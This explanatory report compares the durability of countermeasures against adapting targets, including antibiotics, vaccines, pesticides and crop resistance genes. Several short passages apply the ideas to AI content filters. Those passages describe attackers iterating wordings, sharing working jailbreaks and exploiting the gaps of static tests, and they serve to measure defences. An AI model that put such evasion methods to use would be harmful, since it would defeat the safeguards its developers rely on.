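# How long technical countermeasures last when their targets adapt

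## Why do countermeasures lose their effect when targets adapt?

A countermeasure is a technical means of stopping or limiting a target. Antibiotics act against bacteria, pesticides against insects and weeds, resistance genes in crops against fungi, and filters on AI models against people who try to get forbidden output. All of these targets can change in response, and when they do, the countermeasure works less well or stops working. Some countermeasures have failed within a single growing season, while others have remained effective for over a century.

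Medicine has examples near both ends of that range. Six years after penicillin came into use, most isolates (samples grown from patients) of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in British hospitals were resistant to it (Kennedy and Read, 2017, *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*). Smallpox vaccine worked until the disease was eradicated, because no strain emerged that could spread between vaccinated people. The penicillin figure is approximate. *The Silent Pandemic*, a historical review from 2026, gives the bacteriologist Mary Barber's counts from one London hospital: 12.5% resistant in April 1946, 38% in June 1947 and 59% in 1948. Chambers (2001, *The changing epidemiology of Staphylococcus aureus?*) drew on reports from many places, dated the drug's introduction to 1941, and estimated that resistance took about six years to reach just 25% of hospital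 strains.

Resistance here means a heritable change that lets a target survive or reproduce better under the countermeasure. Plant breeders use the word for a plant's ability to withstand a pest or disease, which this report calls crop resistance. Durability is how long a countermeasure stays effective while people use it widely against targets that could adapt. The idea comes from plant breeding. Lo Iacono, van den Bosch and Gilligan (2013), in *Durable Resistance to Crop Pathogens*, credit the plant pathologist Johnson with perhaps the first definition of durable crop resistance, as resistance that remains effective through a prolonged period of widespread use in conditions that favour the disease. They also point out that "effective", "prolonged" and "widespread" are open to interpretation. Without the condition of widespread use, a countermeasure can look durable merely because few targets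 ever encounter it.

A countermeasure can remain useful after the first resistant strain appears. Kennedy and Read note that the drugs and vaccines they compared kept producing substantial public-health gains after resistance first appeared.

### Four bodies of evidence

Crop breeders have worked with heritable disease resistance for more than a century. In the best-understood cases, a receptor in the plant recognises one molecule that the pathogen makes and triggers a defence that often kills the infected cell and stops the infection. A pathogen that alters the molecule, or no longer makes it, escapes recognition. *Pathogen Population Genetics, Evolutionary Potential, and Durable Resistance* (McDonald and Linde, 2002) describes the usual pattern. Farmers plant a variety with one strong resistance gene over a large area, a strain that escapes recognition multiplies on it, and the gene stops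 protecting the crop. Plant pathologists call this the boom-and-bust cycle.

In human and veterinary medicine, pathogens usually evolve resistance to a drug soon after it is introduced, but they rarely evolve resistance to a vaccine. The penicillin and smallpox cases fit this pattern. Kennedy and Read attribute the difference mainly to vaccines acting earlier in an infection and on more parts of the pathogen.

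Hawkins, Bass and colleagues (2018) observe in *The evolutionary origins of pesticide resistance* that pests often evolve resistance soon after a product's launch, even though most insecticides, herbicides and fungicides are synthetic compounds that no pest had met before. A resistant pest may have an altered version of the protein that the chemical attacks, produce more of that protein, break the chemical down, or pump it out of its cells. Modern pesticides aim at a narrow target to spare other species, and Hawkins and colleagues think this narrowness makes resistance easier to evolve.

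Adversarial robustness is the study of how well machine-learning systems withstand deliberate attack. An attacker may alter an image so that a classifier mislabels it, or word a request so that a chatbot gives instructions its developers trained it to withhold. Developers respond with further training, input and output filters, and detectors for known tricks. They often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker gets the forbidden result. The targets in this field are people, who can study a defence and design an attack for it (an adaptive attack). A static test uses a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand, so it does not account for adaptation.

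### Adaptation and other kinds of loss

A countermeasure can lose its effect even when the target does not change. Insecticide washes off treated bed nets and the fabric tears, which lets through mosquitoes that have no resistance. Immunity can wane after vaccination, leaving a person susceptible again to the same strain. A new net or a booster dose deals with these losses but may not help against a resistant target, so the right response depends on what caused the decline.

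Replacement is harder to separate from adaptation. The bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae* has many types, which differ in the sugar coat around the cell, and the pneumococcal vaccine covers only some of them. After vaccination began, uncovered types became more common. Kennedy and Read do not count such cases as resistance, because the vaccine still works against the types it was meant for. They compare it to a patient who takes a drug for one infection and then catches another, caused by a different bacterium. The patient is ill either way, but replacement and adaptation need different explanations.

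Both can happen together, as they did with this vaccine. Besides the replacement, one covered type acquired genetic material from an uncovered type and so escaped the immunity the vaccine had produced, which Kennedy and Read count as resistance. The seasonal influenza virus also changes enough to undermine each vaccine, but it would do so even without vaccination, under pressure from immunity left by infection.

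### Where resistant variants come from

Resistance cannot spread until some resistant individuals exist. The expected number of new mutants is the population size times the mutation rate. McDonald and Linde give the example of a mutation that arises once per 100,000 individuals. A population of a million should contain 10 mutants, and a population of 100 million, which is realistic for many fungi, bacteria and insects, should contain 1,000. Shrinking the population reduces the number of new mutants proportionally, and experiments that Kennedy and Read cite found resistance more likely to evolve when a microbe population was larger at the start of treatment.

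Resistant variants sometimes exist before the countermeasure does, so resistance can spread without waiting for a new mutation. Délye, Deulvot and Chauvel (2013), in *DNA Analysis of Herbarium Specimens of the Grass Weed Alopecurus myosuroides*, looked for a known herbicide-resistance mutation in dried specimens of black-grass, a weed of arable fields. Botanists had collected the plants between 1788 and 1975, before the herbicides in question went on sale. Of 734 specimens, 685 yielded usable DNA, and one of those, from 1888, carried the mutation on one of its two gene copies. One specimen is too few to show how common the mutation was, and collectors do not pick plants at random, but it does show that the mutation existed nearly a century before the herbicides. Similarly, *The Silent Pandemic* recounts that in 1940 the biochemists Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain found a bacterial enzyme that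 destroys penicillin. They found it in *Escherichia coli*, so their result showed that such enzymes existed but not that *S. aureus* already had one.

Hawkins and colleagues compared how resistance arises to the three main classes of pesticide. Resistance to fungicides seems mostly to begin with new mutations in the protein that the fungicide attacks. Herbicide resistance often builds up from variants of many genes already present in the weed, which together break down the chemical faster. Insects show both patterns. Diamondback moths, a pest of cabbages, evolved resistance to the diamide insecticides within two years of use, a speed that Hawkins and colleagues take as a sign that the variants already existed.

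How resistance can be controlled depends on whether it comes from a new mutation or an existing variant. A new mutation starts in one place, so quarantine might contain it. If the variant already exists across the pest's whole range, quarantine can't help, and growers can only reduce the advantage that their spraying gives it. A new mutation also needs a large advantage to get established from a single copy, so forms of resistance that are weak or harm the pest in other ways are more likely to come from variants that many individuals already carry.

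Recombination, the reshuffling of genes between individuals, adds to genetic variation by bringing separate mutations together. Genes can also come from another species. House mice acquired resistance to rodenticides by interbreeding with the Algerian mouse, which was already resistant. Bacteria share genes even more freely, often on plasmids, small loops of DNA that move from cell to cell.

Chambers's figures for *S. aureus* suggest how much faster resistance can spread when its gene moves easily between strains. The gene for penicillin resistance is usually on a plasmid, which can pass from one strain to another. Doctors reported resistance within one to two years of the drug's introduction, and it took about 6 years to reach 25% of hospital strains. Methicillin is a later relative of penicillin that the penicillin-destroying enzyme does not break down. Resistance to it appeared in under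 a year but took 25 to 30 years to reach the same share. The gene for methicillin resistance is on the chromosome and seldom moves between strains. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two drugs also differed in other ways, including how much of each doctors prescribed. Plasmids also don't fully explain the spread of penicillin resistance. *Using genomics to understand meticillin- and vancomycin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus infections* links its early rise to the spread of a single clone.

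Two countermeasures might also be expected to outlast one because targets resistant to both should be rarer. If resistance to each needs its own mutation, and each mutation arises once per 100,000 individuals, both will arise together about once in ten billion. Cross-resistance, in which one change in the target defeats two or more countermeasures, removes that protection. Kennedy and Read describe a similar case in *Yersinia ruckeri*, a bacterium that infects farmed salmon and trout. Vaccination makes a fish's immune system attack the bacterium in several ways, but in four separate lineages a single mutation in one secretion pathway was enough to evade them. Treatment itself can favour broad resistance. In *Antifungal alternation can be beneficial for durability*, Ballu, Despréaux and colleagues (2023) evolved a wheat fungus in the laboratory under alternating fungicides. Alternation either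 slowed the evolution of resistance or had no effect on it, and the evolved fungus was resistant to a wider range of products.

### How fast resistance spreads

Once resistant individuals exist, their share of the population depends on how well they reproduce compared with susceptible ones. Selection pressure is the reproductive advantage that a countermeasure gives resistant targets over susceptible ones. The fitness cost, which is the disadvantage of resistance where the countermeasure is absent, works against it. For instance, an altered protein may do its normal job less well, or a pump that expels a fungicide may use energy.

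A short calculation shows how these combine. Divide the number of resistant individuals by the number of susceptible ones to get the odds of resistance. Suppose that in every generation the countermeasure reaches a share c of the targets and kills a share k of the susceptible individuals it reaches. A share 1 − ck of the susceptible population then survives to breed. All the resistant individuals survive, but each leaves fewer offspring by a fraction f, the fitness cost. So:

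odds in the next generation = odds now × (1 − f) / (1 − ck)

Suppose a countermeasure kills 99% of the susceptible targets it reaches (k = 0.99) and the odds of resistance start at one in a million. Half the population is resistant when the odds reach 1, which requires them to grow a millionfold. The number of generations this takes is the logarithm of a million divided by the logarithm of the per-generation multiplier.

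| Share exposed (c) | Fitness cost (f) | Multiplier per generation | Generations to half resistant, from odds of one in a million | The same, from one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.2 | about 6 | about 3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | about 20 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | about 30 | about 15 |

Cutting exposure from 90% to 50% more than triples the time resistance takes to spread, and a 20% fitness penalty on resistant individuals lengthens it by another half. Starting with a thousand times more resistant individuals only halves the time. Six generations take six years for an annual weed such as black-grass, but could take two years for an insect that breeds several times a summer.

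Most of the growth happens while resistance is still too rare to notice. At 90% exposure, the resistant share is below 1% after four generations, about 6% after five, and about 85% by the seventh. A farmer would see a product work almost perfectly for several generations and then fail over the next two or three.

By the same formula, resistance declines when f exceeds ck. If resistance reduces fitness by 20% and k = 0.99, exposure would have to fall to about a fifth of the population. If people stop using the countermeasure altogether, any reduction in fitness is enough, given time. *Rise and Fall of Phytophthora infestans Resistance to Non-Specific Fungicide* reports a laboratory case in which the organism that causes potato blight became resistant to the fungicide mancozeb after 200 days of exposure. It lost the resistance at a comparable rate once exposure ended, possibly because resistance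 had made it less aggressive. However, the reduction in fitness can change. Hawkins and colleagues describe compensatory mutations, which can, for example, restore the stability of a protein that the resistance mutation had weakened.

The calculation assumes a haploid target (one with a single copy of each gene), such as bacteria. It also assumes a very large population, constant exposure, no migration, and complete resistance that reduces fitness equally in exposed and unexposed individuals. Insects and most weeds carry two or more copies of each gene, so the spread of resistance also depends on dominance, meaning whether one resistant copy is enough to protect its carrier. While resistance is rare, nearly every resistant copy is paired with a susceptible one. If a single resistant copy gives no protection, the countermeasure kills these carriers too, and resistance spreads far more slowly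 at first. Refuges, areas left without the countermeasure, are meant to exploit this effect.

Chance matters most at the start. A new mutation exists in one individual, which may die or fail to breed for reasons unrelated to the countermeasure. Suppose the population stays constant in size and the number of offspring varies at random around the averages in the table. Then a lone mutant's line dies out about once in ten thousand times at 90% exposure, about one time in five at 50%, and more than one time in three once the 20% penalty applies. Light use of a countermeasure therefore slows the spread of resistance and also makes a new mutant's line more likely to die out.

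Using a countermeasure sparingly can make it last longer without increasing its total benefit. In a model without chance, van den Bosch and Gilligan found that the share of land under a resistant crop made no difference to the total benefit. More land meant more healthy plants for a shorter time, and the two effects cancelled. Lo Iacono and colleagues later added random fluctuations to a model of this kind. The benefit, which they counted as extra days of growth by uninfected plants, now rose with the share of resistant crop, because a pathogen with few plants to live on often died out by chance. They simulated one well-mixed population on land that farmers plant and harvest continuously, with a particular set of parameters, so the result is not a sound basis for advising wheat growers. It does show that the number of remaining targets can matter, which the odds formula leaves out because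 it only follows proportions.

### Which targets adapt fastest

McDonald and Linde tried to use these factors to rank plant pathogens by risk. They hypothesised that a resistance gene's durability depends more on the pathogen population it faces than on the gene itself. In their account, five forces determine a pathogen's evolutionary potential: mutation, population size, the movement of genes between populations, the way the pathogen reproduces, and selection. A pathogen gets 1 to 3 points each for population size, gene movement and reproduction, which add up to a risk score from 3 to 9. They left mutation out of the basic score because they assumed that rates are low and fairly similar, and selection because single-variety farming makes it strong nearly everywhere.

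In this scheme, the most dangerous pathogens have large populations, reproduce both sexually and by cloning, and spread their spores far on the wind. Sex produces new combinations of genes, cloning copies the successful ones intact, and the wind carries them to the next region. The powdery mildews of cereals are an example. The *Fusarium* wilts, soil fungi that only clone themselves and do not travel far on their own, are at the low end of the scale. A population's category can also change. For most of its history in Europe, potato blight had only one mating type and could not reproduce sexually. McDonald and Linde raised their estimate of its risk because the other type arrived, probably in the 1970s.

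One example comes close to a natural experiment, since the same gene was used in every region. The wheat gene *Lr13*, which protects against leaf rust, failed within a few years of release in North America, Europe, South Africa and elsewhere, but worked for more than 20 years in Australia. The Australian rust population has fewer types, perhaps because it descends from a few founders.

McDonald and Linde's wider test, which they called preliminary, gives the scheme modest support at best. For 34 combinations of crop and pathogen, they compared risk scores with how quickly crop resistance had broken down. The rank correlation (1 would be perfect agreement) was 0.36 for mutation and 0.26 for both movement and population size, and only the figure for mutation was statistically significant. For reproduction it was −0.32, the opposite of what the scheme predicts, because pathogens with the supposedly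 riskier systems tended to take longer to overcome resistance. Mutation and movement together reached 0.35, or 0.46 after they removed one outlier, a root-knot nematode that may travel on farm machinery more than its biology suggests. The breakdown times also exclude genes that never failed, so little can be learned from the test about why the most durable resistance lasted.

Some resistance genes last longer than the ranking suggests, and others fail sooner. Barley with the *mlo* gene has stayed resistant to powdery mildew, a pathogen near the top of the ranking. The bacterium that causes leaf spot in tomatoes and peppers reproduces only by cloning and spreads little, yet it has often overcome resistance genes within a single season, including three combined in one plant. Two of the bacterial genes that those plants recognised were on plasmids, which a cell can lose in one step. McDonald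 and Linde's scheme seems most useful as a list of things to find out about a pathogen before relying on a gene, and growers can influence some of them. *Genome Structure and Reproductive Behaviour Influence the Evolutionary Potential* notes that crop rotation and stubble treatment can reduce a fungus's numbers, limit its spread or interfere with its reproduction.

Human attackers adapt by searching for methods that work and sharing them. Someone who wants to get past a filter tries a wording, looks at the response and tries another, perhaps with software that makes thousands of attempts. Once something works, the person can post it online, and others can use it the same day without knowing how it was found. The number of people trying and the variety of their attempts correspond roughly to population size and mutation rate. But a successful attack can spread without anyone dying or reproducing,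 so the odds formula cannot predict how long a defence against people will last.

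## How is the loss of effectiveness measured?

Laboratories can check a target for resistance genes or test how hard it is to kill, and users can report when a countermeasure stops working. Each method detects a different stage of the decline, so a product can pass one test and fail another in the same year.

### Laboratory dose tests

Toxicologists expose groups of insects to different concentrations of an insecticide and estimate the concentration that kills half of them, the LC50. They divide the LC50 of a field population by that of a susceptible strain to get the resistance ratio. If half of the susceptible strain dies at 2 milligrams per litre and half of the field population dies at 20, the ratio is 10.

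The LC50, the concentration that kills half the insects tested, rises when the whole population becomes harder to kill, but a few highly resistant individuals barely affect it. Testers find those individuals by applying a diagnostic dose, which kills nearly all susceptible insects, and counting the survivors. WHO's *Standard operating procedure for testing insecticide susceptibility of adult mosquitoes* (2022) specifies one hour of exposure to a standard concentration and a count of the dead 24 hours later.

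The table compares the two measures in three imaginary populations. It assumes that tolerance follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of dose, and that ten times the LC50 kills about 98% of susceptible insects.

| Population | Resistance ratio | Survivors at a dose that kills 99.9% of susceptible insects |
|---|---|---|
| All susceptible | 1 | 0.1% |
| 5% immune, the rest susceptible | 1.08 | 5.1% |
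| All three times as tolerant as normal | 3 | 1.6% |

When 5% of the insects are immune, the resistance ratio is too close to 1 to distinguish from ordinary variation between tests, but the diagnostic dose leaves fifty times the normal number of survivors. The diagnostic dose detects resistance less well when every insect is three times as tolerant, because it is about 35 times the susceptible LC50 and still kills most of them.

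Testers therefore have to choose how high to set the dose. FAO's *Recommended methods for measurement of pest resistance to pesticide* compares doses expected to kill 99% and 99.9% of normal insects. According to FAO, the lower dose will occasionally give a false alarm, and the higher one will sometimes miss genuine but weak resistance. If a single survivor counts as an alarm, false alarms are more frequent than this suggests. The lower dose would produce one in 63% of samples of 100 fully susceptible insects, and the higher dose in about 10%. FAO advises repeating the test whenever survivors appear and suspecting resistance if they keep appearing.

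Neither test reproduces a pest's exposure in practice. An hour on treated paper differs from a night beside an old bed net or a week on a sprayed leaf, so laboratory results don't directly show how well a product still protects people or crops.

### Counting resistance genes

Laboratories can also use DNA tests to look for resistance alleles, the versions of a gene that make a target resistant, and measure their frequency, which is their share of all copies of the gene. These tests can find the alleles while almost no resistant individuals exist. Suppose that 1% of the copies in an insect population are resistant, and that an insect needs two of them to survive the diagnostic dose. Only one insect in 10,000 has two, so a dose test on 100 insects will almost certainly find no resistant insects. A DNA test on the same 100 insects examines 200 copies and should find about two resistant ones.

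A DNA test finds only the mutations it is designed to detect, so it can miss resistance that comes from another gene, or from many genes with small effects, as herbicide resistance often does. A high frequency of a resistance allele also does not necessarily mean that control has failed. If resistance requires two copies of the allele, only a quarter of the insects are resistant at an allele frequency of 50%, and the frequency has to reach 71% before half of them are.

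The number of copies of a resistance allele an insect needs to survive can vary. Roush and Croft (1986), in *Experimental Population Genetics and Ecological Studies of Pesticide Resistance in Insects*, note that dominance sometimes depends on the dose. Insects with one resistant copy might die under a fresh spray but survive once it has weakened, so the same allele frequency would mean different losses of effectiveness. Roush and Croft also wrote that very little was known about how common resistance alleles were at the start. Without a sample from before the product's release, a frequency of 1% could be a recent rise or the original level. Old collections, such as the black-grass specimens, occasionally provide such a sample.

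### Failures in the field

Many investigations begin when a treatment fails. *Monitoring insecticide resistance*, a guide from the pesticide industry's Insecticide Resistance Action Committee (IRAC), recommends collecting insects where control failed, testing them, and comparing the result with an earlier baseline. In a chapter on cotton pests, Miller describes rising doses and shorter intervals between treatments as the "classic" signs of resistance. Farm records can show both without laboratory work.

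A failed treatment matters more to a grower than a shift in the LC50, but it doesn't reveal the cause. A spray that kills 99% of the susceptible insects it reaches will kill only 79% of all the insects if it covers the whole field but 20% of them are resistant, or if all of them are susceptible but blocked nozzles leave a fifth of the field unsprayed. Only a test on the survivors can distinguish resistance from poor coverage.

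Field reports also come late. A spray that used to kill about 99% of insects still kills 94% when 5% of them are resistant. Six times as many insects survive, but a grower who sees mostly dead ones may not notice.

The time of sampling can also affect the result. Miller describes resistance to pyrethroid insecticides in the Australian cotton bollworm rising and falling each season, and monitoring of the tobacco budworm in American cotton showed a similar pattern. Two surveys of the same district could disagree just because they were done in different months.

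### Attack success rate and effort

For AI defences, the attack success rate is the nearest equivalent to survival at a diagnostic dose. If testers send 1,000 forbidden requests to a filtered model and it answers 20, the rate is 2%. An entomologist who repeats a dose test collects new insects, so the test can detect changes in the population. But a static test reuses the same 1,000 requests, so repeating it on an unchanged filter will give about 2% again, however much attackers have learned in the meantime.

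The rate also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If every attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, half of all attackers succeed within 35 attempts and 87% within 100. A 2% rate could also come from a filter that always blocks 49 topics out of 50 and never blocks the other one. Retrying a blocked topic would then never work, and anyone asking about the unblocked topic would succeed on the first attempt. Testers can tell these filters apart by repeating each request and reporting the results for each request separately.

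Effort is the number of attempts, the hours of skilled work or the money that an attacker needs to succeed. Measuring it shows when a defence delays attackers without stopping them. A filter that raises the typical number of attempts from 35 to 350 is a serious obstacle to someone typing by hand but a small one to someone running a program. Testers need to measure the effort of both finding an attack and reusing it, because a wording that took one attacker 40 hours to find may take another only a minute to copy. Neither effort nor the success rate shows how much harm an answer could do. Some tests may count an attack as successful even when the forbidden instructions it produces are wrong.

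### When has a countermeasure failed?

All these measures change gradually, so the time to resistance depends on what level counts as failure. In the earlier calculation, the countermeasure reaches half of the targets, resistance has no fitness cost and its odds start at one in a million. Resistant individuals then make up 1% of the population after about 14 generations, half after 20 and 90% after 23. A study could report any of these numbers as the countermeasure's lifetime.

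The differences can be much larger when chance plays a part. In *Assessing the durability and efficiency of landscape-based strategies to deploy plant resistance*, Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues (2018) simulated 50 years of cereal rust, a fungal disease, in landscapes of about 150 fields, with a resistant variety on 80% of the land. They recorded when a mutant able to overcome the resistance first appeared, when it first infected a resistant plant, and when it became established, which they defined as 50,000 infections of resistant plants. Beyond that number, the mutant had less than a 1% chance of dying out.

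With one resistance gene, mutants appeared, infected a resistant plant and became established, all within a year. With a pyramid of two genes in the same plant, mutants still appeared quickly, but the first infection of a resistant plant took 8.3 years on average and establishment took 20.7 years. A mutant spore had to land in a resistant field, and on susceptible plants the double mutant infected only a quarter as well as the original strain. Rimbaud and colleagues think that many of the mutant populations then died out between seasons, when few infections survive. The 90% range for establishment ran from 0.9 to 50 years, so even an exact endpoint gives a poor forecast for any one landscape. Rimbaud and colleagues also set the mutation rates so that a single gene would fail within a year. The simulation is useful for comparing endpoints and strategies, but it does not predict how many years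 resistance will last in real wheat.

Entomologists have agreed on clearer categories for Bt crops, which make insect-killing proteins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. Tabashnik's *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* sorts cases by how far resistance has gone, where a case is one pest species' response to one Bt protein in one country. "Early warning" means a significant, heritable decrease in susceptibility that does not yet meet the criteria for practical resistance. "Practical resistance" means that more than half of the individuals are resistant and that reduced control has been reported in the field. Of the 80 cases up to August 2024, 30 had reached practical resistance.

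The second condition for practical resistance links the laboratory result to damage on farms, so the category depends on someone noticing and reporting that damage. The corn earworm in the United States shows why the categories need to be separate. Tabashnik lists it as practically resistant to one Bt protein, Cry1Ac, and at the early-warning stage for another, Vip3Aa.

Benefits often continue well after adaptation is first detected, as Kennedy and Read found for drugs and vaccines. The result was similar in the rust simulation for partial resistance, which slows the fungus without stopping it. Over 50 years, the fungus wore away only 19% to 26% of the partial resistance on average, depending on which part of its life cycle the resistance slowed. Plants with partial resistance also had less disease over the whole period than plants with the single strong gene, which protected them completely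 for less than a year. A study that recorded only the first sign of adaptation would miss most of the benefit of partial resistance.

### Johnson's definition and its alternatives

Johnson's definition of durable resistance sets no thresholds for "effective", "prolonged" or "widespread". Breeders could therefore disagree about whether a gene that stays effective for eight years on a tenth of a country's wheat provides durable resistance.

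Later authors have also changed the definition. Bourguet (2016), in *Combining Selective Pressures to Enhance the Durability of Disease Resistance Genes*, requires wide cultivation but not a prolonged period. Bourguet proposes measuring durability as the time until pathogens that overcome the gene have spread, and calls the frequency of these pathogens that counts as failure "clearly arbitrary". Rimbaud, Fabre and colleagues (2021), in *Models of Plant Resistance Deployment*, reviewed 69 modelling studies and found that the choice of threshold can change the results considerably. The models treat durability as a length of time with several possible endpoints, although it was originally a quality that a variety either had or lacked.

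Johnson writes in *Classical Plant Breeding for Durable Resistance to Diseases* that widespread and prolonged use identifies durable resistance, and that no single genetic model explains it. This criterion has the practical advantage of relying on experience instead of a theory about genes, but breeders can apply the label only after such use. Short trials do not solve this problem. Bourguet points out that most comparisons of ways to deploy resistance genes lasted one or a few seasons and did not allow for pathogen evolution, so they measured disease control instead of durability.

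In response to these problems, van den Bosch and Gilligan (2003), in *Measures of Durability of Resistance*, compared three measures in one mathematical model:

- Invasion time is the expected wait until a strain that can infect the resistant crop arises or arrives, and then establishes itself. A new strain establishes with probability 1 − 1/R, where R is the average number of new infections that each infection causes. If such a strain turns up every two years and R is 2, half of the arrivals die out and the expected wait is four years.
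- Takeover time starts with the strain already present at a low level and ends when it makes up 90% of the pathogen population.
- Extra healthy growth is the number of additional days of uninfected crop growth before the strain takes over. It stands in for yield.

They derived a formula for extra healthy growth when no pathogens arrive from outside:

extra healthy growth = ln(final density of the adapted strain / its density at release) / (infection rate × spore-producing units per infection)

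The formula does not include the share of land under the resistant crop, which is the cancelling effect described in the first section. Because of the logarithm, making the adapted strain ten times rarer at release adds a fixed amount of healthy growth instead of multiplying that growth by ten.

The choice among the three measures can change which actions seem worthwhile. With 90% of the land under the resistant crop, cutting the arrival of adapted strains to a quarter more than tripled the invasion time but hardly changed the takeover time, which is calculated with the strain already present. Growers would therefore need to know whether the strain had already reached their region before deciding whether a quarantine was worthwhile.

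Another weakness of the 90% threshold is that a share of the pathogen population can stay below any threshold merely because few fields carry the resistance. For this reason, Rimbaud and colleagues counted infected resistant hosts in the rust simulation instead of using population shares.

Measuring extra healthy growth requires no threshold. Lo Iacono and colleagues use this measure to define resistance as effective for as long as using it adds to the harvest. It seems the most useful of the three measures for a grower, but it is hard to apply outside a model because someone would have to estimate what the same fields would have produced without the resistance gene.

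### Countermeasures that have not failed yet

Historical comparisons include countermeasures that still work, so their full lifespans are unknown. Suppose that three of five countermeasures failed after 3, 5 and 9 years, and that the other two still work after 10 and 20. The failures average 5.7 years, which leaves out the two that have lasted longest. Counting those two as if they had failed today gives an average of 9.4 years, which is also too low because both will last longer.

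Statisticians call the two unfinished records censored because each countermeasure outlasted its observation period by an unknown amount. The Kaplan-Meier method uses each record until it ends. At each failure, it multiplies the estimated share still working by the fraction of countermeasures still under observation that did not fail.

| Year of failure | Working just before | Working just after | Estimated share still working |
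|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 60% |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 40% |

The estimate first falls to half or below at year 9, so the median lifetime is 9 years. With only five records, a change in one can alter this result. If the countermeasure that failed at 9 years had instead gone out of use while it still worked, the estimate would have stayed at 60% and there would be no median.

The method also assumes that records that end early are no different from the others. This assumption fails when breeders withdraw a variety because it has started to weaken. Recording that variety as "still working when last seen" would make the group look more durable than it was.

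Simulations, too, can end before a countermeasure fails. When Rimbaud and colleagues combined a major resistance gene with strong partial resistance that delayed the fungus's spore production, the fungus had still not overcome the gene after 50 years in 42% of the runs. An average that counts those runs as 50 years understates how long the combination lasts.

### Counting use as well as years

Measuring only how long a countermeasure lasts can favor one that is little used. Suppose one resistant variety grows on 10,000 hectares for 20 years without failing, and another grows on a million hectares and fails after 4 years. The first has lasted five times as long, but it has protected 200,000 hectare-years of crop (hectares multiplied by years), against 4 million for the second. The first has also been exposed to far fewer pathogens that might have overcome it. Van den Bosch and Gilligan make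 a similar objection to takeover time, which is longest when a variety covers so little land that it adds little to the total yield.

Researchers can run the Kaplan-Meier calculation on hectare-years, prescriptions or attempted attacks instead of years, but these units don't show how long the use lasted. A million hectares for one year and 10,000 hectares for a century both come to a million hectare-years, but the pest has a hundred times as many generations to adapt in the second case. Researchers can report both use and time to avoid choosing between them.

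For AI defences, the equivalent of widespread use is the number of serious attempts to break them. A filter on a little-known product might last two years because nobody competent has tried to break it.

### Which cases reach the record

Even a careful analysis can go wrong if some cases are more likely to be published than others. Suppose 20 out of 100 countermeasures fail within five years, and researchers write up nine in ten of the failures but only one in ten of the others. The literature would contain 18 failures and 8 successes, which suggests a failure rate of 69% when the real one is 20%. Failures can also be underreported. A company may keep quiet about a failing product, and resistance may go unreported in a region where nobody has tested for it.

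McDonald and Linde's comparison of crops and pathogens left out genes that never failed. Tabashnik's categories partly avoid this omission by including cases with no significant decrease in susceptibility. Those cases still include only pests that someone has tested, so the count best describes monitored populations.

### Erosion and late discovery in AI defences

The date when someone breaks an AI defence can also be misleading. An unchanged filter will treat the same input much the same next year as it does today. If an attacker discovers a year after release that some wording gets past the filter, that wording would probably have worked on the first day. The year then measures how long people took to find and publish the weakness.

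Erosion means that the defence has become worse at stopping attacks it used to stop, which can happen when the developer retrains the model behind a filter or connects it to new tools. Developers who keep the original version can distinguish erosion from a weakness that existed at release. Suppose a filter stopped 990 of 1,000 attacks at release. If the current version stops only 900 of the same attacks, it has eroded. If it still stops 990 of them but only 600 of 1,000 newly invented ones, and the original version also stops about 600 of the new ones, the weakness existed at release.

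Some cases fall in between. A detector of AI-generated images may fail on pictures from a generator released after the detector was. The detector would have failed on such pictures from the start, but nobody could make them then. It makes more sense to count this as erosion, because the detector gave real protection until the new generator arrived.

When a defence has eroded, the period during which it worked is known. When a weakness is discovered late, its publication date gives only the latest possible date of the first break, since someone may have used the weakness earlier and kept it secret. Pesticides rarely raise this problem in the same form, because a herbicide still kills nearly every plant while resistance is rare, whereas a wording that defeats a filter can work for anyone who reads it.

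## How long has disease resistance bred into crops lasted?

Single genes for disease resistance have often failed within a decade of wide planting, though a few have lasted much longer. How long a gene lasts depends partly on what the pathogen has to change to overcome it.

### The gene-for-gene relation

Harold Flor, an American plant pathologist who studied rust on flax in the mid-twentieth century, found that each resistance gene in the plant had a counterpart in the fungus. The resistance gene codes for the receptor described in the first section. Its counterpart, called an avirulence gene, codes for the protein that the receptor detects. The fungus releases such proteins to help it infect the plant, for example by weakening the plant's defences. Infection fails only when the plant has the resistance gene and the fungus has a working copy of the matching avirulence gene. Pathologists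 call a strain virulent if it can infect the plant despite the resistance gene.

The fungus can escape by deleting the avirulence gene, switching it off, or changing a small part of the protein so that the plant's receptor no longer detects it, as Petit-Houdenot and Fudal (2017) explain in *Complex Interactions between Fungal Avirulence Genes and Their Corresponding Plant Resistance Genes*. Deleting the gene also removes the protein's function, which a small change can preserve, but fewer of the possible mutations allow escape that way.

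This relation produces the boom-and-bust cycle. Where every plant carries the resistance gene, avirulent strains leave no offspring, and a virulent mutant spreads without competition. When the gene fails, breeders release a variety with another one, and the cycle starts again. In the formula from the first section, complete crop resistance corresponds to k = 1, and c is the share of land that carries the gene. According to Valent (2025), in *Dynamic Gene-for-Gene Interactions Undermine Durable Resistance*, Flor understood that a resistance gene should last longer if the pathogen seldom mutates to overcome it.

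### Stem canker in oilseed rape

Stem canker, also called blackleg, is a fungal disease that rots the stem base of oilseed rape (canola). Growers in continental Europe rely almost entirely on resistant varieties to control it. In *Breeding and management of major resistance genes to stem canker/blackleg in Brassica*, Vasquez-Teuber, Rouxel and colleagues (2024) trace the use of the main resistance genes.

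| Gene | Region | First commercial use | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rlm2* | France | 1970 | 1972 |
| *Rlm4* | France | 1971 | about 1999, after interrupted use |
| *Rlm1* | France | 1992 | 1999 |
| *Rlm3* | Western Canada | 1995 | gradual, 1997 to 2010 |
| *LepR3* with *RlmS-LepR2* | Eyre Peninsula, Australia | 2000 | 2003 |
| *Rlm7* | France | 2002 | 2022 |

These lifespans depend on when counting starts and how breakdown is defined. *Rlm1* lasted seven years from its first release, but four from 1995, when the variety that made it popular came out. Vasquez-Teuber and colleagues say it broke down after five years, by which time more than 90% of French isolates were virulent, while Petit-Houdenot and Fudal say three.

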